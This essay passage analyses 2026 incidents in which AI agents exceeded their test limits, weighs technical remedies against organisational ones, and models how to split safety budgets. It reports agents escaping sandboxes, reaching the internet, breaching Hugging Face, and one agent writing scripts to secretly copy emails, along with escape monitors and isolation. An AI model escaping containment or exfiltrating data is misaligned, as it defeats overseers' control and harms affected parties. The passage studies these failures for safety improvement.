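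Anthropic's own evidence comes from an experiment on *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get a high score by cheating. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly.

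Comparing a model before and after training gives much stronger evidence than investigating one accident. The result suggests that repairing flawed training tasks is a worthwhile targeted measure. But the researchers used a high concentration of flawed tasks, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few such tasks do among thousands of sound ones. The researchers also used a second AI model to simulate the effects of every action, and real systems may respond differently.

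OpenAI found a further cause that is easy to act on. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution.

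A targeted remedy can create a new problem in AI development too. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI disclosed in November that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

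### Causes and remedies side by side

The two companies reported both technical and organisational causes. The table groups their accounts by problem and lists the remedies each side of the debate would recognise as its own.

| Problem | Technical remedy | Organisational remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeded the limits of a test (both companies) | train models to stop safely; repair flawed training tasks | approve each repaired task before reuse |
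| Agents could reach the internet (both) | stronger isolation | outside testers check the isolation before each evaluation |
| Real-time monitoring did not cover the tests (both) | software that detects an escape attempt and ends the run | compulsory monitoring for tests of the most capable models |
| Early warnings did not lead to action (OpenAI) | automatic alerts | clear rules on who responds and who can stop a run |
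| Reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about training tasks (Anthropic) | more precise detection | stricter grounds for dismissing a warning |

Every problem has both targeted and broad remedies, and several causes could be classed under either. OpenAI already had monitoring software and ran it on much of its other work, so applying it to these tests was a management decision, even though the lack of monitoring looks like a technical gap. Repairing the faulty instruments at Texas City would also have been a management decision.

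A simple calculation shows why such decisions matter. Suppose that a safeguard cuts the risk a hundredfold wherever it runs, but that a tenth of equally dangerous tests run without it (the tenth is invented). The remaining risk, as a share of what it would be with no safeguard at all, is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The total risk therefore falls only about ninefold. Making the safeguard ten times better would increase the reduction to about tenfold, while halving the share of tests without it would increase the reduction to about seventeenfold. A developer whose safeguards work very well but are missing from some tests should first extend them to more tests. If the safeguards already covered nearly every test, improving them would matter more.

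Developers can't apply every safeguard to every test, because some tests are meant to show what a model can do without safeguards. For those tests, developers have to rely on isolation, monitoring and people who can stop the run. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

The companies' earlier efforts show the weaknesses of both approaches. On 5 July, six days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage the agents had caused. The team removed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the affected software, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The team had corrected specific faults without learning why the agents kept looking for them.

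In April Anthropic had begun a much broader effort to improve security across the company, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the July incidents happened. The effort may have prevented other accidents, as Anthropic suspects, but a broad programme can still miss a specific hazard.

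After the incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and halted its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused one kind of training for models it planned to release. A pause removes the hazard while it lasts, but any later benefit depends on what people do with the time. Anthropic used its pause to build software that blocks escape attempts as they happen. The commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released newer models by 19 November.

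A *safety case*, which Kroll and colleagues call an assurance case, can combine targeted and broad measures. The developer makes a limited claim, such as that agents cannot reach the internet during a particular test, and presents evidence for it. It also names the people who must challenge the claim and decide whether it holds. The evidence is mostly technical, but the safety case is worth little unless someone has the authority to stop the test.

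Developers seem to accept that they need both targeted and broad measures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and policy, and notes that many of these goals require large efforts across departments. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told Hindustan Times that protections must cover both the AI and the system around it.

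### What the incidents can show

OpenAI's account allows a rough comparison of a technical remedy with an organisational one. The monitor would have given more than a day's warning. But in late May, about six weeks before the breach, one of the company's teams had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

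Better communication could therefore have given OpenAI far more time than better software could. Whether it would have prevented the breach is less certain, because it is clear only in hindsight which warnings mattered. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If many harmless events looked like the one in May, and a rule sent all of them to senior staff, those staff would soon start to ignore them.

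The number of incidents also makes the published cases a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Companies and journalists describe the most serious or surprising incidents, and nobody has published a comparison with tests that had the same weaknesses but caused no harm. Incident counts will be as hard to interpret as near-miss reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems, which could by itself raise the number of known incidents.

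In late 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. This is an allegation and, like other findings of poor culture after an accident, it needs to be checked against the culture at developers that had fewer incidents.

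Even that comparison could mislead if every developer is equally rushed, as in Rose's example of a population in which everyone smokes. Anthropic reported that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. Competition may well have put OpenAI under similar pressure.

Outside assessments will probably produce better evidence about technology than about management. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its models and internal systems. According to ITPro, they will examine how the models behave, how OpenAI trains them and whether its monitoring and safeguards work. None of the four has the specific task of finding out how managers handle warnings. This fits Kroll and colleagues' point that narrow technical measures attract attention partly because they are easier to score.

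AI developers could still test organisational measures more easily than chemical companies can, because they run so many evaluations. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company could send realistic false alerts to randomly chosen teams, some with extra training and some without. If 60 per cent of untrained teams and 80 per cent of trained teams responded correctly (both figures are invented), researchers would need only about 80 drills in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would learn whether training makes people quicker to stop a dangerous run, but not how many breaches this would prevent.

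## How to divide money and effort between the two

Developers who accept that they need both targeted and broad measures still have to decide how much money and effort to put into each. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted the AI safety field to spread its effort over many lines of work, and compared this to investors spreading their money over many companies. They argued that one researcher can sensibly pursue whichever approach looks best, but a field that puts everything into one approach has nothing to fall back on if that approach fails.

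Hendrycks and Woodside gave the example of reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding good results. Early AI safety researchers concentrated on it, but the two thought more of those researchers should have worked on other kinds of deep learning, which by 2022 looked at least as promising. AI developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily to train language models, so dropping it in 2022 would also have been a mistake.

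One reader replied that the comparison with investors fails. Investors spread their money to make their returns vary less, and they accept a lower average return in exchange. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe wants the lowest possible chance of it and has no reason to accept a higher chance for the sake of a steadier result.

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent. A cautious project is certain to lower it to 8 per cent. A risky project is equally likely to lower it to 4 per cent or to achieve nothing, which leaves 7 per cent on average. A disaster is therefore less likely with the risky project, though an investor might prefer the cautious one.

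The objection is sound, so the case for splitting a budget needs another basis. Splitting can make a disaster less likely if each measure has diminishing returns, if one measure makes the other work better, or if people learn from trying both. The reader who objected also leaned towards a varied portfolio, because of what the field would learn from it.

### When each halving costs more than the last

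Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to divide a budget among layers of protection. They write the probability that a given risk causes human extinction as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Halving any of these halves *p*, so a funder should ask which one the money can reduce by the largest proportion. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the catastrophe will almost certainly become global, and a funder can do little to lower *g*, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids, which lowers *c*, and securing food supplies, which lowers *e*.

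As funders use up the cheap ways to strengthen one layer, the other layers become better value. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend spending on all three layers, but only when the budget is large enough to use up the best opportunities in one of them.

The same reasoning applies to engineering and culture. Suppose that spending *x* units of money on engineering and *y* on culture leaves this fraction of the original risk (the formula is invented):

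(1 + x)⁻² × (1 + y)⁻¹

Each halving costs more than the one before. With culture, the first halving takes 1 unit, the next takes 2 more and the one after that takes 4 more. The risk is lowest when a little more money would cut it by the same proportion through either measure, which happens when

2 ÷ (1 + x) = 1 ÷ (1 + y).

With ten units to spend, this gives 7 for engineering and 3 for culture, and leaves 1/8² × 1/4 = 1/256 of the risk. Spending all ten on engineering leaves 1/121, more than twice as much. A company with only one unit should spend it all on engineering and fund culture only when its budget is larger.

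The answer changes if returns are exponential, meaning that each unit spent on a given measure cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Suppose each unit spent on engineering cuts the remaining risk by 40 per cent and each unit spent on culture cuts it by 30 per cent. The company should then spend everything on engineering. The table shows the fraction of the risk that remains in each case.

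| Engineering | Culture | Each halving costs more | Exponential returns | Exponential, stronger measure unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1/121 | 1/165 | 1/58 |
| 7 | 3 | 1/256 | 1/104 | 1/73 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/216 | 1/77 | 1/77 |
| 0 | 10 | 1/11 | 1/35 | 1/58 |

With exponential returns, each unit of engineering removes less risk than the one before. The first removes 40 per cent of the original risk and the second removes 24 per cent. But the benefit of culture shrinks equally fast, because less risk remains for it to reduce. Diminishing returns therefore justify splitting resources between the two only if each further halving of the risk takes more money or effort than the last.

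In the last column, nobody knows which measure is stronger. Engineering may cut the risk by 40 per cent per unit and culture by 30, or the other way round, with equal probability. An even split now gives the lowest average risk, because putting everything into the weaker measure by mistake would leave so much of the risk in place. This is close to the investors' reasoning, but the aim is still to make a disaster less likely, not to get a steadier result.

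The advice to fund only the stronger measure also depends on both measures acting on the same risk. Suppose a plant has 100 units of risk, of which 50 respond only to engineering and 50 only to better management, and each unit of money halves the remaining risk in the part it is spent on. Spending ten units of money on engineering leaves just over 50 units of risk, while spending five on each leaves about 3.

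Returns can also increase at first. If spending on culture in the first model had no effect below 4 units, the best split would be 6 units on engineering and 4 on culture, leaving 1/245 of the risk. If it had no effect below 8 units, the company should spend everything on engineering.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores interactions between layers. They also leave open whether extra money does more good against specific risks or against underlying conditions that weaken many defences. To illustrate how one event can weaken a defence against another, they cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to the airport where the collision happened, and the congestion prevented aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

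### A fourth layer or a better culture

In the earlier illustration, each of three layers missed 5 per cent of dangerous events in the well-run half of organisations and 15 per cent in the badly run half. A targeted measure that gave every organisation a fourth layer, as good or bad as its others, would make it about 6.8 times less common for all the layers to fail together. A broad measure, such as a culture programme that brought every badly run organisation up to the better standard, would make it 14 times less common.

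However, culture programmes often fail. If the programme succeeds in a share *s* of the badly run organisations and does nothing in the rest, the rate of joint failure is

½ × 0.05³ + ½ × [s × 0.05³ + (1 − s) × 0.15³].

To match the fourth layer, *s* must be about 92 per cent.

| Badly run organisations improved | Reduction in joint failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9-fold |
| 80% | 3.9-fold |
| 92% | 6.8-fold |
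| 100% | 14-fold |

The required success rate is so high because even a few badly run organisations that don't improve would account for most of the remaining failures. The trials of culture programmes give no reason to expect 92 per cent of organisations to improve, least of all the badly run ones.

Costs may change the comparison, because only the badly run half of organisations need the programme, while the fourth layer went to all of them. If inspectors can tell which organisations are badly run, they can require the fourth layer only there. This reduces joint failures 5.5-fold at half the cost of requiring it everywhere. The programme would have to succeed in 88 per cent of the badly run organisations to match that reduction.

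The kind of layer matters too. The calculation assumes that a badly run organisation will neglect its new layer as much as its old ones. But a device that needs little attention, such as an earth bank that contains spilled liquid, may work equally well in a badly run organisation. If it missed only 5 per cent of events in every organisation, it would reduce joint failures 20-fold, more than even a perfect culture programme would.

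The programme looks better when a plant has many hazards. If twenty hazards each have three layers of protection, adding a fourth to each means buying twenty devices, while one programme could improve all sixty existing layers.

Doing both would reduce joint failures 280-fold, well above the 96-fold reduction from multiplying the separate effects, because the organisations that had been badly run would now look after the fourth layer too. But few joint failures remain after a successful programme, so the fourth layer would prevent only about 8 per cent as many as it would without the programme. The company should check whether the same money would do more good against another hazard.

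### When one measure needs the other

Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that effort should be spread because many factors multiply together to determine how safe a technology is, so neglecting some of them is like setting them to zero. This is right if the chances of success multiply. But with independent layers of protection, the chances of failure multiply, so one excellent layer can make up for a poor one.

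A leak alarm helps only if it detects the leak and an operator acts on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the alarm detects 90 per cent of leaks and operators act on half of the alarms. Together they stop 45 per cent of leaks. Improving detection to 99 per cent would raise this only to about 50 per cent, while getting operators to act on 90 per cent of alarms would raise it to 81 per cent.

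Researchers in Britain tested a similar combination in operating theatres. *Safer delivery of surgical services* (McCulloch, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) describes five controlled experiments in five hospitals, covering 453 operations. The experiments used teamwork training from aviation and two ways of correcting faulty work systems, a standard operating procedure and Toyota's "lean" method of improving quality. Three experiments tested one of these three measures alone, and two combined the training with a change to work systems.

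Teamwork training alone improved teamwork but not technical performance. Only training combined with the lean method greatly improved both. The evidence on changing work systems alone is less clear, since the researchers' summary reports no improvement in team performance but their later pooled analysis found some. The results support combining the measures to improve how teams work, but McCulloch and colleagues could not show that patients did better, and they recommended a much larger trial.

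*Quality Improvement in Surgery Combining Lean Improvement Methods with Teamwork Training*, a paper on one of these combinations, gives a reason to expect such a result. Studies found that high-reliability organisations design and standardise their processes carefully and also strongly emphasise teamwork and communication.

The surgical checklist may also need both. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017, *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*) offered all hospitals performing surgery in South Carolina a twelve-part programme for introducing the checklist, because teams must change their behaviour to use it effectively. Each hospital that joined formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives.

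### Which should come first

When one measure depends on another, people should usually start with whatever limits the other. If 99 of every 100 alarms are false, managers can't expect operators to treat each one as an emergency, so engineers should first make the alarm more accurate. If the alarm is already accurate but operators get into trouble for stopping production, managers should first make it safe for them to stop. The Texas City refinery, for example, needed to deal with its backlog of recommended actions before encouraging more reports.

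Some options, such as designing out a dangerous chemical, become more expensive with time, while managers can start protecting people who report problems at any time. The design change should therefore come first, even if protecting people who report problems offers slightly better value today.

Hendrycks and Woodside pointed out that broad measures can make later targeted ones more effective and more likely to be adopted. A company with a good safety culture, for instance, is more likely to install a new safeguard. But they thought researchers may have to develop targeted measures before anyone knows they are needed, because AI systems can gain new abilities unexpectedly. This is a reason to start some work of both kinds early.

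### Paying to find out

Suppose a company can afford one safety measure at each of its 20 plants (the numbers are again invented). A device is certain to cut the risk by 25 per cent. A culture programme has an even chance of cutting it by 40 per cent or doing nothing, so it cuts the risk by 20 per cent on average. If the company had to make a single permanent choice, it should fit the device everywhere.

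It could instead try the programme at ten plants for three years, with the device at the other ten, and then use whichever worked better at all 20. The average cut would be 22.5 per cent during the trial. Afterwards it would be either 40 or 25 per cent, with equal probability, or 32.5 per cent on average. Over 20 years the company would therefore cut the risk by

(3 × 22.5 + 17 × 32.5) ÷ 20 = 31 per cent.

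This assumes that switching is free and that the trial gives the right answer. Because explosions are so rare, the company would have to judge the programme by leaks or by tests of its safety equipment. If it learned nothing useful from these, it would have accepted slightly more risk for three years and gained nothing.

### One person's choice and a whole field's

How one donor should divide her money depends on what others have already spent, so the best split for the whole field is a poor guide. In the first budget model, suppose that others have spent 7 units on engineering and 1 on culture. A small additional amount then reduces the risk twice as much if spent on culture as if spent on engineering. A donor with 2 units should therefore give both to culture, which brings the field to the best split of 7 and 3. This applies the reasoning behind Ord's argument about neglected work to a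 smaller budget.

Donors who don't know one another's plans may together give too much to one measure. If three donors each gave 2 units to culture, the field would end with 7 units on each measure and 1/512 of the original risk. The best division of the same 14 units would leave about 1/607. Donors could avoid this by announcing their plans or giving in turn.

People choosing a career also have to consider what they are good at. The reader who objected to the comparison with investors reported being much more productive in one kind of research than in anything else they had tried. If an engineer gets five times as much done designing valves as running training courses, she should switch to training only if it is more than five times as valuable as the same amount of design work.

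Hendrycks and Woodside agreed that individuals may do best by specialising, but they worried that people with similar opinions would all choose the same speciality. A large funder can correct this more easily than any single researcher because it can see which kinds of work have too few people.

### Facts to collect

Nobody will know the exact formula for a real plant or industry, but a decision-maker can look for facts that would change the choice:

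- which hazards account for most of the risk, and which of them each measure would reduce
- what the next sum of money would achieve, as opposed to what past spending achieved on average
- how often each layer of protection fails when tested, and whether the same plants do badly on every layer
- whether a new device would rely on the same power supply, staff and maintenance as the existing ones
- what share of alarms are false, and what share of real ones staff act on
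- how often similar programmes have worked in badly run organisations, and how long the benefits lasted
- which options will soon become expensive or impossible
- whether a trial could give a clear answer in time to affect the decision

Rough answers will often be enough to choose a sensible split. In the first budget model, any split from 5–5 to 8–2 leaves at most about a fifth more risk than the best one. Overlooking a link between two measures can do much more harm. If operators ignore half of all alarms, even a perfect detector will stop only half of the leaks.
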